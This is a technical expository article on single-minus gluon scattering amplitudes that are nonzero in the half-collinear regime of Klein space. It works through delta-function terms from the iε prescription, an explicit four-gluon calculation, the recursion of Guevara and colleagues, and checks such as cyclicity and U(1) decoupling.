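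The coordinates z and z̃ run along the two diagonal directions of the torus. *Soft Algebras for Leaf Amplitudes* (2024) treats them as real, independent light-cone coordinates, so light rays on the torus would follow lines of constant z or constant z̃. Fixing z and varying z̃ traces out a circle, which Guevara and colleagues call a null circle, along which the two angles change at equal rates. Half-collinear gluons all lie on one such circle, and the direction of each arrow gives a gluon's position on it.

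### How special are these momenta?

A massless momentum has three free components, since the fourth follows from the other three. Momentum conservation imposes four conditions on n gluons, so their possible configurations form a space of 3n − 4 dimensions. A half-collinear configuration has one number for the common z and two for each arrow, and requiring the arrows to sum to zero removes two, leaving 2n − 1 dimensions. Momentum-conserving gluons must therefore satisfy (3n − 4) − (2n − 1) = n − 3 extra conditions to be half-collinear.

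| Gluons | Dimensions of all configurations | Dimensions of half-collinear ones | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 11 | 3 |

It may seem surprising that one condition is enough for four gluons, which have six angle brackets. The reason is that momentum conservation already restricts the z's. Let dₐ = zₐ − z₁ be the amount by which the z of gluon a differs from that of gluon 1. If the arrows sum to zero, the other two conservation equations combine into

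d₂λ̃₂ + d₃λ̃₃ + … + dₙλ̃ₙ = 0.

This gives two equations for n − 1 unknowns, so in general n − 3 of the differences are free. Setting those to zero makes the rest vanish too.

With the four arrows of the example, the equations are d₂ + d₃ + d₄ = 0 and d₃ + 3d₄ = 0. The solutions are d₂ = 2s, d₃ = −3s and d₄ = s for any real number s. Each value of s gives a set of four gluons that conserves momentum, with the same arrows and the same square brackets throughout. The angle brackets are

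- ⟨12⟩ = −2s, ⟨13⟩ = 3s, ⟨14⟩ = −s
- ⟨23⟩ = 5s, ⟨24⟩ = s, ⟨34⟩ = −4s.

They all vanish at s = 0, which is the half-collinear case. At any other value of s, no bracket of either kind is zero. The momenta are then generic, so the old arguments hold and the single-minus amplitude is zero.

In the general formula of Guevara and colleagues, delta functions, which are zero except where their argument is zero, impose the extra conditions. An ordinary amplitude has four delta functions, which enforce conservation of momentum. The single-minus amplitude has n + 1, of which n − 1 set the angle brackets ⟨1a⟩ to zero and two make the arrows sum to zero. This is again n − 3 more than an ordinary amplitude has.

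### The usual collinear limit

Physicists have studied parallel gluons for decades, but usually in the limit where two gluons approach the same direction while the others stay apart. In this limit, both brackets of the pair go to zero, and the amplitude approaches a simpler one with a single gluon in place of the pair, times a factor that typically grows without bound.

One can also send only the angle bracket to zero. Miller calls this the holomorphic collinear limit, and uses it to check how a one-loop amplitude with n gluons reduces to one with n − 1. The merged gluon keeps the common λ, and its λ̃ is the sum of the original two. An extra term in the reduction is trivially zero in the full collinear limit, but in the holomorphic limit Miller needs momentum conservation to show that it vanishes.

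In the half-collinear regime, the angle bracket of every pair of gluons is exactly zero, rather than just approaching zero. This distinction matters in the four-gluon example. The single-minus amplitude is zero for every nonzero s, so its limit as s approaches zero is also zero, and we cannot tell from that limit whether there is a contribution at s = 0 itself.

### Three gluons

With three gluons there are no extra conditions. Conservation of momentum gives d₂λ̃₂ + d₃λ̃₃ = 0 for the differences. If [23] is nonzero, λ̃₂ and λ̃₃ are not parallel, so the only solution is d₂ = d₃ = 0 and all the angle brackets vanish. If [23] is zero, the other square brackets vanish too, and the angle brackets can be nonzero. The first case applies to amplitudes with one minus gluon, and the second to those with two.

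Chang and Ma (2022), in *Missing Corner in the Sky*, note that three massless particles in Minkowski space conserve momentum only if they are all parallel or one has zero energy. For this reason, physicists commonly regarded the three-particle amplitudes as zero and moved to Klein space when they needed them. Chang and Ma obtained nonzero results in Minkowski space by using external states that combine all energies instead of states with definite momentum. For gluons, the parallel case gives zero, so the contribution comes entirely from the case where one particle has zero energy.

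In Klein space the three arrows form a triangle, and the three brackets [12], [23] and [31] are equal. The single-minus amplitude given earlier therefore becomes

[23]³ / ([12][31]) = [23].

This still has to be multiplied by the delta functions for momentum conservation. Rewriting two of them as conditions on the differences d₂ and d₃ introduces a factor of 1/|[23]|, because δ(kx) = δ(x)/|k|. This factor cancels the size of the bracket and leaves only its sign. Apart from delta functions and a constant factor, the three-gluon amplitude is +1 if the arrows 1, 2, 3 go clockwise around the triangle and −1 if they go anticlockwise.

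In *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) describe the amplitudes with more gluons as a natural generalisation of this one. They check that a supersymmetric version of the general formula reduces to the known three-particle result.

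## Why do the arguments fail there, and where does a nonzero value come from?

In the half-collinear regime, each of the three arguments for a vanishing amplitude involves a division by zero. The arguments therefore fail, but that alone doesn't make the amplitude nonzero. The nonzero value comes from the propagators, whose denominators also vanish there. The Feynman rules add a small imaginary number to each denominator. Physicists usually drop it from tree amplitudes because it has no effect at generic momenta. If we keep it, the four-gluon amplitude contains a spike exactly where all the angle brackets vanish.

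### The counting argument

The counting argument uses |1⟩ as the reference spinor for every plus gluon, so the polarization vector of plus gluon a has ⟨1a⟩ in its denominator. This denominator is zero in the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues call this the loophole in the argument. Their preprint misprints the numerator here as |r⟩⟨a|, though the definition a page earlier correctly has |a]⟨r|. The misprinted version combines two spinors of the same kind, so it isn't a four-vector.

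If the plus gluons instead share a reference r not proportional to the common λ, the dot products between their polarization vectors still vanish, because they contain ⟨rr⟩. But the dot product of the minus gluon's polarization vector with that of plus gluon a is proportional to ⟨1r⟩[sa], where s is the minus gluon's reference. No choice of s makes this zero for every a, unless the λ̃ spinors of the plus gluons are all parallel. One pair of polarization vectors can therefore contract with each other. The other n−2 must contract with n−2 momenta, and a tree built from three-gluon vertices provides exactly that many.

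So the numerators of these diagrams can be nonzero, but their denominators are zero because every internal line carries the total momentum of a group of half-collinear gluons, which always squares to zero. This leaves nonzero numbers divided by zero, and we need a method other than counting to find their sum.

### Supersymmetry and delta functions

The supersymmetric argument ends with one equation for each plus gluon a:

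⟨1a⟩ × A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) = 0.

The amplitude f satisfies x f(x) = 0, where x is the angle bracket. If f is an ordinary function, it must be zero everywhere except possibly at x = 0, and a finite value at a single point contributes nothing to any integral. But the delta function δ(x) also satisfies this equation.

To picture a delta function, take a narrow bump centred on x = 0 and shrink its width to zero while keeping its area fixed. The height grows without limit, so δ(x) has no ordinary value at x = 0. Its definition is instead its effect inside an integral. For any smooth function g,

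∫ δ(x) g(x) dx = 2π g(0).

Most textbooks have 1 in place of 2π. Guevara and colleagues include the 2π to avoid writing it in many other formulas, and the calculation below uses their convention.

The integral of x δ(x) g(x) is the value of x g(x) at x = 0, which is zero. Hence x δ(x) = 0, so δ(x) solves the equation, and it is the only nonzero solution up to a constant factor. The derivative δ′(x), for example, is not a solution, because x δ′(x) = −δ(x).

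Since there is an equation for each of the n−1 plus gluons, the amplitude must have the form

C × δ(⟨12⟩) δ(⟨13⟩) ⋯ δ(⟨1n⟩).

The delta functions confine the amplitude to the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues say one can also prove this restriction by induction. But the identity doesn't determine C, which could still be zero.

In N=4, the theory with the most supersymmetry, we can see directly why one minus gluon becomes enough for a nonzero amplitude. Physicists collect all the theory's amplitudes into a single expression, using four extra variables η for each particle. These variables anticommute, so swapping two of them changes the sign of their product. A term that contains all four of a particle's η's describes it as a minus gluon, and a term with none of them describes it as a plus gluon. Terms with one, two or three describe gluinos and spinless particles.

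Supersymmetry requires conservation of the supermomentum, the sum of λᵢηᵢ over all particles. Each λ has two components and each particle has four η's, so the supermomentum has eight components. At generic momenta all eight are independent, so every term needs at least eight η's to satisfy the conservation law, which is the number carried by two minus gluons.

In the half-collinear regime, λᵢ = cᵢλ, so the supermomentum becomes λ times the sum of cᵢηᵢ. Brandhuber and colleagues point out in their paper on the supersymmetric amplitudes that only four of its eight components are then independent. An amplitude therefore needs only four η's to be nonzero, and they can all belong to a single minus gluon. In the frame where all the λ's are equal, the amplitudes for gluons, gluinos and spinless particles are the same.

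### The missing iε

In the half-collinear regime, the third argument multiplies P², which is zero, by a current J that is infinite. To define this product, we have to go back to the propagators that make up J.

The full Feynman propagator is 1/(p² + iε), where ε is a small positive number that goes to zero at the end of the calculation. In ordinary spacetime, this iε prescription makes waves of positive energy travel forward in time. It also specifies how to handle p² = 0, where 1/p² is undefined.

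Writing x for p², we can separate the real and imaginary parts:

1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²).

The real part is close to 1/x, except within about ε of x = 0, where it passes smoothly through zero. As ε shrinks, it becomes the principal value of 1/x, written PV(1/x). To integrate a principal value, one leaves out a small gap centred on x = 0 and then lets the gap close. The large positive and negative contributions on either side cancel.

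The imaginary part is a bump. Its height is 1/ε, half of its area lies within a distance ε of zero, and its total area is π however small ε is. In the limit it is therefore a delta function, or half of one if the area of δ(x) is 2π:

1/(x + iε) = PV(1/x) − (i/2) δ(x).

With the textbook normalization, the last term is −iπδ(x).

When x is nonzero, the delta function vanishes and the principal value is 1/x, so the earlier derivation of the current could ignore ε at generic momenta. Guevara and colleagues repeat the derivation with the iε included. Each angle bracket between neighbours in the denominator then has an imaginary part, and the current gains terms made of delta functions.

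### Four gluons in full

The four-gluon amplitude is the smallest that was thought to vanish, and each of its diagrams needs only one propagator. The calculation below uses the recursion in the appendix of the gluon preprint, with gluon 4 as the minus gluon.

Use the frame in which every gluon has λ = (1, z), and take r = (0, 1) as the reference spinor. Then every ⟨ra⟩ equals 1, and the recursion for the current simplifies to

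(P² + iε) × J(A and B together) = sum over splits of [AB] × J(A) × J(B),

where [AB] is the square bracket of the summed λ̃ spinors in A and in B. For a single gluon, J = 1. Let

x = ⟨12⟩ = z₁ − z₂ and y = ⟨23⟩ = z₂ − z₃.

**Two gluons.** Gluons 1 and 2 have P² = x[12], so

J(1, 2) = [12] / (x[12] + iε) = 1 / (x + iε sg₁₂),

where sg₁₂ is the sign of [12]. The second step divides the numerator and denominator by [12]. This changes the size of ε, which doesn't matter, but if [12] is negative it also reverses the sign of the imaginary part. In the same way, J(2, 3) = 1/(y + iε sg₂₃).

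**Three gluons.** There are two splits. Either gluons 2 and 3 join first and then meet gluon 1, or gluons 1 and 2 join first and then meet gluon 3. Together they give

(P² + iε) × J(1, 2, 3) = a/(y + iε sg₂₃) + b/(x + iε sg₁₂),

with a = [12] + [13] and b = [13] + [23].

**The fourth gluon.** To get the amplitude, multiply J(1, 2, 3) by −iP², which removes the last propagator, and by the delta functions for momentum conservation. Two of these make the λ̃ spinors add up to zero and one fixes z₄. The fourth makes gluon 4 massless, and for this P² must vanish. Since ⟨13⟩ = x + y,

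P² = x[12] + (x + y)[13] + y[23] = ax + by.

Setting aside the first three delta functions, we have

−i δ(ax + by) × ( a/(y + iε sg₂₃) + b/(x + iε sg₁₂) ).

Without the iε, the two fractions would add up to (ax + by)/(xy). The delta function sets the numerator to zero, which gives the old result of zero as long as x and y are nonzero.

We now keep the iε and split each fraction into its two parts. On the line ax + by = 0, we can write x = bt and y = −at, so the principal values are −PV(1/t) and +PV(1/t). They cancel everywhere on the line, including at t = 0.

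**The delta terms.** The first fraction also contributes

−(i/2) sg₂₃ × a δ(y) δ(ax + by).

Because of δ(y), we can set y = 0 in the other delta function, which leaves δ(ax). Stretching the variable by a makes the bump narrower by a factor |a|, so δ(ax) = δ(x)/|a|. The size of a then cancels and only its sign remains:

−(i/2) sg₂₃ sg(a) δ(x) δ(y).

The second fraction gives −(i/2) sg₁₂ sg(b) δ(x) δ(y) by the same steps. The two delta terms have no reason to cancel, and their sum is

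−(i/2) × ( sg(a) sg₂₃ + sg(b) sg₁₂ ) × δ(x) δ(y).

**Momentum conservation.** The λ̃ spinors add up to zero, so λ̃₂ + λ̃₃ = −λ̃₁ − λ̃₄. Substituting this into a gives −[14], which is [41]. Similarly, b = [34]. The −i from this sum and the −i in front of the amplitude multiply to −1, which by convention belongs to the prefactor. What remains is the stripped amplitude:

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄ ).

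Here δ(x) and δ(y) set z₁, z₂ and z₃ equal, and the delta function that fixes z₄ sets it to the same value. The amplitude is therefore nonzero only in the half-collinear regime, as the supersymmetric argument requires.

Each product of signs is a product of two stripped three-gluon amplitudes. Each of these amplitudes is the sign of a single square bracket, and in the delta term of a propagator the internal gluon is exactly massless, like a real particle. In sg₁₂ sg₃₄, the first sign is therefore the amplitude for gluons 1 and 2 to merge, and the second is the amplitude for the merged gluon to meet 3 and 4. The factor ½ comes from the i/2 in the propagator.

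### A numerical example

The previous section used the spinors λ̃₁ = (−3, −4), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 1) and λ̃₄ = (1, 3) as an example. There gluon 1 was the minus gluon, but Guevara and colleagues note that the final formula doesn't depend on which gluon it is. The brackets [12], [23], [34] and [41] are −4, −1, −2 and −5. All four signs are negative, both products are +1, and

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ (1 + 1) = 1.

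That section also moved the gluons slightly out of the half-collinear regime, with ⟨12⟩ = −2s and ⟨23⟩ = 5s for a real number s, and left open whether there is a contribution at s = 0 itself. With the iε we can see what happens. In this example a = −5 and b = −2, and the two fractions add up to

1/(s + iε/2) − 1/(s − iε/5).

If ε is 0.001, the magnitude of this expression is about 0.0007 at s = 1 and 7,000 at s = 0. Making ε ten times smaller divides the first number by ten and multiplies the second by ten, but the integral over s remains −2πi. We get the textbook zero if we fix s at a nonzero value and let ε go to zero, but this misses the delta function, which we find by integrating over s first.

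Colour order matters too. With the same momenta but the gluons in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the two fractions become

1/(s − iε/5) − 1/(s − iε/3).

Both imaginary parts now have the same sign. The expression still has a peak of 2,000 at s = 0 when ε is 0.001, but a broader dip of the opposite sign surrounds it, and the total area is zero. The delta terms cancel, so the stripped amplitude is 0 for this ordering.

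### How much depends on the iε?

Serrani and Skvortsov (2026) obtain the same four-gluon formula in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*. They compute the two diagrams separately in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of gluon theory with the same single-minus tree amplitudes. In each diagram, they replace the propagator with its delta term. One sign in each product comes from this delta term, and the other comes from rewriting the delta functions for momentum conservation.

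Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4*, start from a curved spacetime and extract the flat-space amplitude from it. For generic momenta, they derive that a prefactor times the amplitude equals zero. They point out that the prefactor vanishes in the half-collinear regime, so the equation no longer forces the amplitude to vanish. The supersymmetric argument has the same gap. At the end they add the iε to the propagators and recover the two products of signs. Because the iε is added at that late stage, and Strominger is an author of both papers, the agreement between the papers is better evidence for the algebra than for the choice of prescription.

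That choice does matter. Serrani and Skvortsov consider a more general propagator, in the textbook normalization of the delta function:

PV(1/p²) − iπ α(p) δ(p²).

A propagator solves its defining equation for any choice of the function α. Feynman's prescription is α = 1. The retarded and advanced propagators, which describe waves that only follow or only precede their source, have α equal to plus or minus the sign of the energy. In the four-gluon amplitude, each product of signs is multiplied by the α of the internal gluon. If α is zero, the propagator is a pure principal value and the amplitude vanishes even in the half-collinear regime.

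Rotations and boosts in Klein space can turn any massless momentum into any other, including one with the opposite sign of energy, so α must be constant for the propagator to respect these symmetries. At four gluons, the choice of this constant only rescales the whole amplitude. Guevara and colleagues use the standard Feynman propagator and mention that others have considered different prescriptions in Klein space. Brandhuber and colleagues argue that delta terms are required because they follow from the Feynman rules with the standard iε, and that other tree amplitudes have them too.

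### The general form

For any number of gluons, with gluon 1 as the minus gluon, Guevara and colleagues write the amplitude as

A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) = i²⁻ⁿ × ⟨r1⟩ⁿ⁺¹ / (⟨r2⟩⟨r3⟩⋯⟨rn⟩) × A₁₂…ₙ × δ(⟨12⟩) δ(⟨13⟩) ⋯ δ(⟨1n⟩) × δ²(⟨r1⟩λ̃₁ + … + ⟨rn⟩λ̃ₙ).

The power of i comes from the factors of −i. For four gluons there were two, one from the internal propagator and one from removing the last gluon's propagator. With three gluons there is no internal propagator, so only the second factor remains.

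The fraction gives the amplitude the right helicities. Multiplying a gluon's λ by a positive number t and dividing its λ̃ by t must multiply the amplitude by t² for a minus gluon and t⁻² for a plus gluon. For gluon 1, the numerator contributes tⁿ⁺¹, and each of the n−1 delta functions that contain λ₁ contributes t⁻¹, which leaves t². A plus gluon appears once in the denominator and once in a delta function, which gives t⁻². In the graviton paper by Guevara and colleagues, the powers in the fraction are n+3 and 3 instead of n+1 and 1, because a graviton has twice the helicity of a gluon.

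The last factor, δ², is a pair of delta functions, one for each component of the sum in parentheses. In a general frame, it requires the arrows to add up to zero.

The reference spinor r can be any spinor not proportional to the common λ. Replacing it with another multiplies every ⟨ri⟩ by the same number k. This multiplies the fraction by k² and divides the pair of delta functions by k², so the amplitude stays the same.

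All the remaining information is in the stripped amplitude A₁₂…ₙ. In the frame with λ = (1, z) and r = (0, 1), every ⟨ri⟩ is 1 and the formula reduces to

i²⁻ⁿ × A₁₂…ₙ × δ(z₁ − z₂) δ(z₁ − z₃) ⋯ δ(z₁ − zₙ) × δ²(λ̃₁ + … + λ̃ₙ).

The stripped amplitude then depends only on the λ̃ spinors. Brandhuber and colleagues find that in other frames, reversing the signs of a gluon's two spinors can also change the stripped amplitude's sign, and they define a modified version whose sign stays the same.

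Although the stripped four-gluon amplitude depends only on signs, the full amplitude does depend on the gluons' energies. The frame hides this because it gives the polarization vectors unusual units. Guevara and colleagues also write the formula with polarization vectors that have no units, by sharing the energy ω equally between λ and λ̃. This introduces a factor of

|ω₁ / (ω₂ω₃⋯ωₙ)|,

which is 3 in the numerical example, where ω₁ is −3 and the others are 1. Including the delta functions for momentum conservation, the amplitude falls as the n-th power of the energy when one scales up all the gluons together.

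## What values do the amplitudes take?

For four gluons, the stripped amplitude is

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄ ).

Each product of signs is +1 or −1, so the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1, and all three occur. Let gluon 1 be the minus gluon, and let the plus gluons have ω = 1. Then the plus gluons' arrows are (1, z̃), and the arrow of gluon 1 is minus their sum.

| z̃ of gluons 2, 3, 4 | [12] | [23] | [34] | [41] | A₁₂₃₄ |
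|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | −4 | −1 | −2 | −5 | +1 |
| 0, 3, 1 | −4 | −3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, −1, 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −7 | 0 |

The first row is the example from the earlier sections.

### Chambers and walls

To see how the value changes between these points, fix z̃₂ = 0 and z̃₄ = 3 and let z̃₃ vary. The four brackets are then

[12] = −3 − z̃₃, [23] = −z̃₃, [34] = z̃₃ − 3, [41] = z̃₃ − 6.

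Each of them changes sign once, and the amplitude changes by 1 each time.

| z̃₃ | A₁₂₃₄ |
|---|---|
| below −3 | −1 |
| −3 to 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | +1 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 |
| above 6 | −1 |

The first and third rows of the earlier table are the points z̃₃ = 1 and z̃₃ = −1. The second row belongs here too, because multiplying its z̃ values by 3 gives (0, 9, 3). This multiplies every bracket by 3, so the signs don't change.

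Guevara and colleagues call the regions of constant value chambers and the boundaries between them walls. With more than four gluons, the walls also involve brackets of summed spinors. The notation [2|34] means the bracket of λ̃₂ with λ̃₃ + λ̃₄, and sg(2|34) is its sign. The gluons on each side of the bar are always consecutive in the colour order.

Cutting the cyclic order in three places gives three groups of gluons whose arrows add up to zero. The brackets between the groups, taken in order, are therefore all equal, so each choice of three cuts gives only one distinct bracket. For n gluons there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 of these brackets, which is 4 for four gluons, 10 for five and 20 for six.

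### The recursion

Guevara and colleagues compute the stripped amplitude for any number of gluons with a recursion that is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams but slightly simpler. The recursion uses ordered lists of gluons and all the ways of cutting a list into consecutive blocks, which they call ordered partitions. For example, the list (2, 3, 4) has four ordered partitions: 234, 2|34, 23|4 and 2|3|4.

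**The vertex factor.** Suppose a list is cut into k blocks with total arrows K₁, …, Kₖ. For the cut between block j and the next, compare the bracket of everything on the left and everything on the right with the bracket of the two adjacent blocks:

Rⱼ = [K₁ + … + Kⱼ , Kⱼ₊₁ + … + Kₖ] / [Kⱼ , Kⱼ₊₁].

The vertex factor V is the product of the signs of the adjacent brackets [Kⱼ, Kⱼ₊₁] if every ratio Rⱼ is negative, and zero otherwise. A second factor V̄ is the same product if every ratio is positive, and zero otherwise. The preprint writes these conditions as step functions, which equal 1 for a positive argument and 0 for a negative one. With two blocks, the only ratio is 1, so V is zero and V̄ is the sign of the bracket. With one block, there are no adjacent blocks to compare, and both factors are 1.

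**The preamplitudes.** Each list S has a number Ā(S), its preamplitude. It is 1 for a single gluon and 0 for a pair. For a longer list,

Ā(S) = − sum over cuts into three or more blocks of V × Ā(S₁) × Ā(S₂) × ⋯ × Ā(Sₖ).

**The final sum.** To get the stripped amplitude, set gluon 1 aside and cut up the list of the others:

A₁₂…ₙ = sum over all cuts of (2, …, n) of (V̄ − V) × Ā(S₁) × ⋯ × Ā(Sₖ).

The V terms in this sum add up to zero, because the definition of the preamplitudes makes those with three or more blocks add up to −Ā of the whole list, and the uncut list contributes +Ā. So we can drop V from the last step and keep only V̄. Guevara (2026), in *Gluons and Knots*, writes the recursion in this shorter form, as a sum over trees with V̄ at the root and −V at every other vertex.

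For four gluons, any cut of (2, 3, 4) that leaves a pair contributes nothing. The uncut list contributes −V and the complete cut contributes V̄. The two ratios are [2|34]/[23] and [23|4]/[34]. At the first point of the table they are 4 and 5/2, both positive, so V is zero and V̄ = sg₂₃ sg₃₄ = +1. At the second they are 4/3 and 1/2, so V is again zero, but V̄ = sg₂₃ sg₃₄ = −1. At the third they are −2 and 7/4, so V and V̄ are both zero. These results agree with the formula.

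### Where the recursion comes from

The derivation starts from the Berends–Giele current, which is built by joining shorter lists of gluons into longer ones. In the frame of the four-gluon calculation, and without the iε, the current is 1/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯).

If we keep the iε, each factor of the chain has the form 1/(z₁ − z₂ + iε sg₁₂). Joining two shorter chains then gives the longer chain plus a remainder, which is −V times delta functions that set all the z's in the list equal.

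The full current therefore has more terms than the chain. For each way of cutting the list into blocks, it contains a chain that links the blocks, and each block comes with its preamplitude and delta functions that make its gluons half-collinear. The total momentum of such a block is massless, so the block acts as a single gluon in the chain. Each remainder combines several blocks into one larger block, which is how −V enters the definition of the preamplitudes.

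The last step is to multiply by P² and let the last gluon become massless, as for four gluons. The uncut term has no pole at P² = 0, so it drops out. Each of the other chains gives V − V̄, and the overall prefactor flips the sign, so each contributes V̄ − V to the amplitude.

### The master identity

Both the remainder and the massless limit follow from one identity, which Guevara and colleagues call the master identity. For real numbers a₁, …, aₘ and variables b₁, …, bₘ, take the sum of m fractions. The i-th has aᵢ in the numerator, and its denominator is the product of all the factors (bⱼ + iε) except the i-th. Then

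δ(a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ) × (sum of the fractions) = i¹⁻ᵐ × (p₊ − p₋) × δ(b₁) δ(b₂) ⋯ δ(bₘ),

where p₊ is 1 if all the a's are positive and 0 otherwise, and p₋ is 1 if they are all negative and 0 otherwise.

For two terms, p₊ − p₋ is half the sum of the signs of a₁ and a₂, and the identity becomes

δ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) × ( a₁/(b₂ + iε) + a₂/(b₁ + iε) ) = −(i/2) ( sg(a₁) + sg(a₂) ) δ(b₁) δ(b₂).

This is the four-gluon calculation of the previous section, with b₁ equal to ⟨12⟩ sg₁₂ and b₂ equal to ⟨23⟩ sg₂₃.

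Splitting every fraction into a principal value and a delta function, as we did above, becomes messy when several denominators are multiplied together. Guevara and colleagues take a Fourier transform instead, treating each b as an energy and giving it a matching time t.

1. Write the delta function on the left as an integral over a new variable γ, with the integrand e to the power −iγ(a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ). The integrals over the b's then separate.
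2. The integral over a bⱼ that has a denominator gives a step function, up to a constant. It is 1 when γaⱼ is greater than tⱼ and 0 when it is smaller.
3. In the i-th fraction, bᵢ has no denominator, and its integral gives a delta function at γaᵢ = tᵢ. Together with the aᵢ in the numerator, this is the derivative with respect to γ of the missing step function.
4. By the product rule, the sum of all m fractions is the derivative of the product of all m step functions. Its integral over γ is the value of that product at γ = +∞ minus its value at −∞.
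5. At +∞ the product is 1 only if every a is positive, and at −∞ only if every a is negative. The result is p₊ − p₋.

The answer doesn't depend on any of the times, so it transforms back into delta functions of the energies.

The ratios Rⱼ appear because they relate P² to the squared momenta of adjacent blocks:

P² = R₁ × (squared momentum of blocks 1 and 2) + R₂ × (squared momentum of blocks 2 and 3) + …

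In the recursion, P² has its own propagator, so it is one of the b's. If its coefficient is 1, the others are −R₁, −R₂ and so on. The coefficients can't all be negative, since one of them is 1, and they are all positive only if every ratio is negative, which is the condition for V. In the last step, P² is zero and its propagator is gone, so the coefficients are the ratios. These can be all positive or all negative, which is why both V̄ and V appear.

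### Five and six gluons

Guevara and colleagues solve the recursion explicitly for up to six gluons. The three-gluon amplitude is sg₁₂. For five gluons the terms are, in a slightly different order from theirs,

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ¼ [ sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg(12|34) + sg₁₂ sg₄₅ sg(12|3) + sg₂₃ sg₄₅ sg(1|23) + sg₂₃ sg₅₁ sg(23|4) + sg₃₄ sg₅₁ sg(2|34)

+ sg₄₅ sg₅₁ sg(12|34) − sg₄₅ sg(1|23) sg(12|3) − sg₅₁ sg(2|34) sg(23|4) ].

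The five terms on the first line match the five colour-ordered diagrams with three-gluon vertices. In each, both internal gluons are exactly massless, and the three signs are three-gluon amplitudes, as in the four-gluon case. Serrani and Skvortsov mention in a footnote that larger amplitudes also have another kind of contribution, which appears here on the second line. It comes from products of two principal values, which do not cancel completely, unlike the single principal values for four gluons.

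A star-shaped set of arrows shows that the extra terms matter. Take

λ̃₁ = (2, 0), λ̃₂ = (−2, 1), λ̃₃ = (1, −2), λ̃₄ = (1, 2), λ̃₅ = (−2, −1).

These form a slightly squashed five-pointed star when placed head to tail. The brackets between neighbours are all negative, and the other five in the formula are all positive. Each of the eight terms is then +1, so the amplitude is 8/4 = 2. The first line alone would give 5/4, which is not an integer.

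The recursion gives the same value with less work. For the list (2, 3, 4, 5), the complete cut has ratios 2/3, −1/2 and 2/3, so both vertex factors vanish. Cuts that leave a pair vanish as usual. The remaining cuts are 2|345 and 234|5. The preamplitudes of 345 and 234 are both −1, and the brackets [2|345] and [234|5] are both −2, so each has sign −1. Each cut therefore contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1.

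The recursion only adds and multiplies factors of −1, 0 and 1, so the amplitude is always an integer, even though the explicit formulas contain fractions.

Guevara computes the amplitudes for a family of such stars. Up to sign, they are Catalan numbers: 2 for five gluons, 5 for seven and 14 for nine. Catalan numbers count, for example, the ways to cut a polygon into triangles. An exhaustive check up to nine gluons found no larger value for an odd number of gluons. The stars lie outside the decay region R1, where one gluon comes in and the rest go out. In R1 the amplitude never exceeds 1 in size, and a short product formula replaces the sum.

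The six-gluon formula has 32 terms, each a product of four signs, and the preprint follows it with the comment "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

| Gluons | Terms | Overall factor | Brackets | Chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | ½ | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | ¼ | 10 | 24 |
| 6 | 32 | ⅛ | 20 | 209 |
| 7 | not given | not given | 35 | 3,424 |

The chamber counts are from Guevara, who counts chambers that differ only by a cyclic relabelling of the gluons as one and ignores spurious walls, where a bracket changes sign but the amplitude does not.

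Spurious walls first appear with five gluons. Only two of the eight terms contain sg(1|23), and together they are

¼ sg₄₅ sg(1|23) × ( sg₂₃ − sg(12|3) ).

At the wall [1|23] = 0, the arrow of gluon 1 is a multiple c of λ̃₂ + λ̃₃, so [12|3] = (1 + c)[23]. If c is greater than −1, the two signs in parentheses are equal and the terms cancel on both sides of the wall, so the amplitude does not jump. If c is less than −1, arrow 1 points opposite to λ̃₂ + λ̃₃ and is longer than it, and the amplitude jumps by +1 or −1.

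Guevara finds that the jump at every real wall is plus or minus a product of smaller amplitudes (or a single smaller amplitude, if the other factor is trivial). At generic momenta, tree amplitudes split into products of smaller ones at their poles. The stripped amplitude has no poles, and its jumps factorize instead.

### Consistency conditions

Any colour-ordered amplitude must satisfy several conditions. Guevara and colleagues list five and report that the solution of the recursion satisfies them all, although none is obvious from the recursion.

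The amplitude must be cyclic, meaning that moving the first label to the end of the list doesn't change it. The recursion treats one gluon differently from the others, so checking cyclicity tests whether the last step handles that gluon correctly. The check also detects missing diagrams. For four gluons, the shift turns sg₂₃ sg₄₁ into sg₃₄ sg₁₂ and vice versa, so a formula with only one of these products would fail.

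Reflection symmetry requires that reversing the order of the gluons multiply the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ. Each term contains n − 2 brackets, and every bracket changes sign under reversal, so the amplitude is multiplied by (−1)ⁿ⁻² = (−1)ⁿ.

**U(1) decoupling.** This is the photon relation from the first section. For gluon 1 moving among three others, the condition is

A₁₂₃₄ + A₁₃₄₂ + A₁₄₂₃ = 0.

At the first point of the table, with z̃ equal to 0, 1 and 3, the other two brackets are [13] = −1 and [24] = −3. The second amplitude is ½(sg₃₄ sg₂₁ + sg₁₃ sg₄₂) = ½(−1 − 1) = −1, and the third is ½(sg₄₂ sg₃₁ + sg₁₄ sg₂₃) = ½(1 − 1) = 0. The three amplitudes sum to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

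The same holds at any other point, because the six products cancel in pairs. For example, sg₂₃ multiplies sg₄₁ in the first amplitude and sg₁₄ in the third. If the two products in A₁₂₃₄ had a relative minus sign, or different coefficients, these pairs would no longer cancel.

**Kleiss–Kuijf relations.** These extend the previous condition to several gluons that move at once, and reduce the number of independent orderings from (n−1)! to (n−2)!, or from 24 to 6 for five gluons. The example in the preprint is

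A₁₂₃₄₅ + A₁₂₃₅₄ + A₁₂₄₃₅ + A₁₄₂₃₅ = 0,

in which only gluon 4 moves, so it is also a case of U(1) decoupling. For the star, the explicit formula gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. This tests the composite signs such as sg(12|34), which do not occur with four gluons.

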